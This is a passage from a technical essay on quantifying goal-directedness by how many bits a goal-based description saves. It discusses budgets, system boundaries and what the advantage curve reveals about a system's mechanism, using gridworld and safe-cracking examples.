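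The comparison is weak because physicists can convert a velocity from one frame to another by a simple rule, but the advantage at one budget doesn't determine the advantage at another. Only a change of programming language has something like a conversion rule, since it shifts description lengths by at most a constant, though it can also change running times.

The budget has a natural value only when the predictions are for a particular person or machine. The choice of device class is harder to justify, because no purpose requires tables of a certain size. Allowing every program that fits the budget is the least arbitrary choice, but it makes the advantage much harder to estimate.

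The boundary drawn around the system matters as much as any of these. Suppose the gridworld seeker consists of a navigation unit that reads the map and a motor that follows its instructions. If the boundary includes both, describing the seeker's moves by the goal of reaching the red balloon takes 198 fewer bits than using a table of positions. If the boundary includes only the motor, its inputs are the instructions, and the rule "obey" predicts every move and takes only a few bits to state, so the goal saves nothing.

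Choosing the boundary that gives the largest advantage would favour large systems. For example, two seekers with different balloons would have an advantage of 396 bits if counted as one system. Dividing the advantage by the number of moves corrects for this. An observer who tries many boundaries should also subtract the bits needed to name the best one, up to about 100 for a system made of 100 parts. With these corrections, the observer can use the data to help choose the boundary, but somebody still has to decide what the parts are.

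### What the whole curve implies about the mechanism

Agreement across many budgets can reveal something about a system's mechanism. Take the version of the measure in which the devices include every program that fits the budget and the planner's running time is free. Suppose a system needs at most *T* steps for each move, and its mechanism takes *L* bits to describe. A copy of the mechanism is then one of the devices. On average, no model has a lower loss on the system's moves than this copy, so a goal can save at most the *L* bits needed to state it:

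$$\mathbb{E}[A_T]\le L.$$

If the average advantage at budget *T* is larger than *L*, the system must take more than *T* steps per move. An advantage that stays large over a wide range of budgets rules out every mechanism that is both short and fast.

For the 1,000 safes, the advantage falls from about 30,000 bits at 2¹⁰ guesses per safe to 10,000 at 2³⁰. Any system that opens them all must therefore store more information if it can make fewer guesses. The list stores 40,000 bits and makes no guesses, while the searcher stores a few hundred bits and may need 2⁴⁰ guesses per safe. A third system could store the first ten bits of each combination and search for the other thirty.

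The curve is the same for all three, so an observer can't use it to tell them apart. The observer can infer more from the curve by also knowing how much the hardware can store. If a chip opens all 1,000 safes, has room for only 10,000 bits and receives no outside help, it must do computation equivalent to about a billion guesses per safe. The observer can learn this without knowing how the chip works, but can't learn whether the chip contains anything that represents the goal of opening safes.
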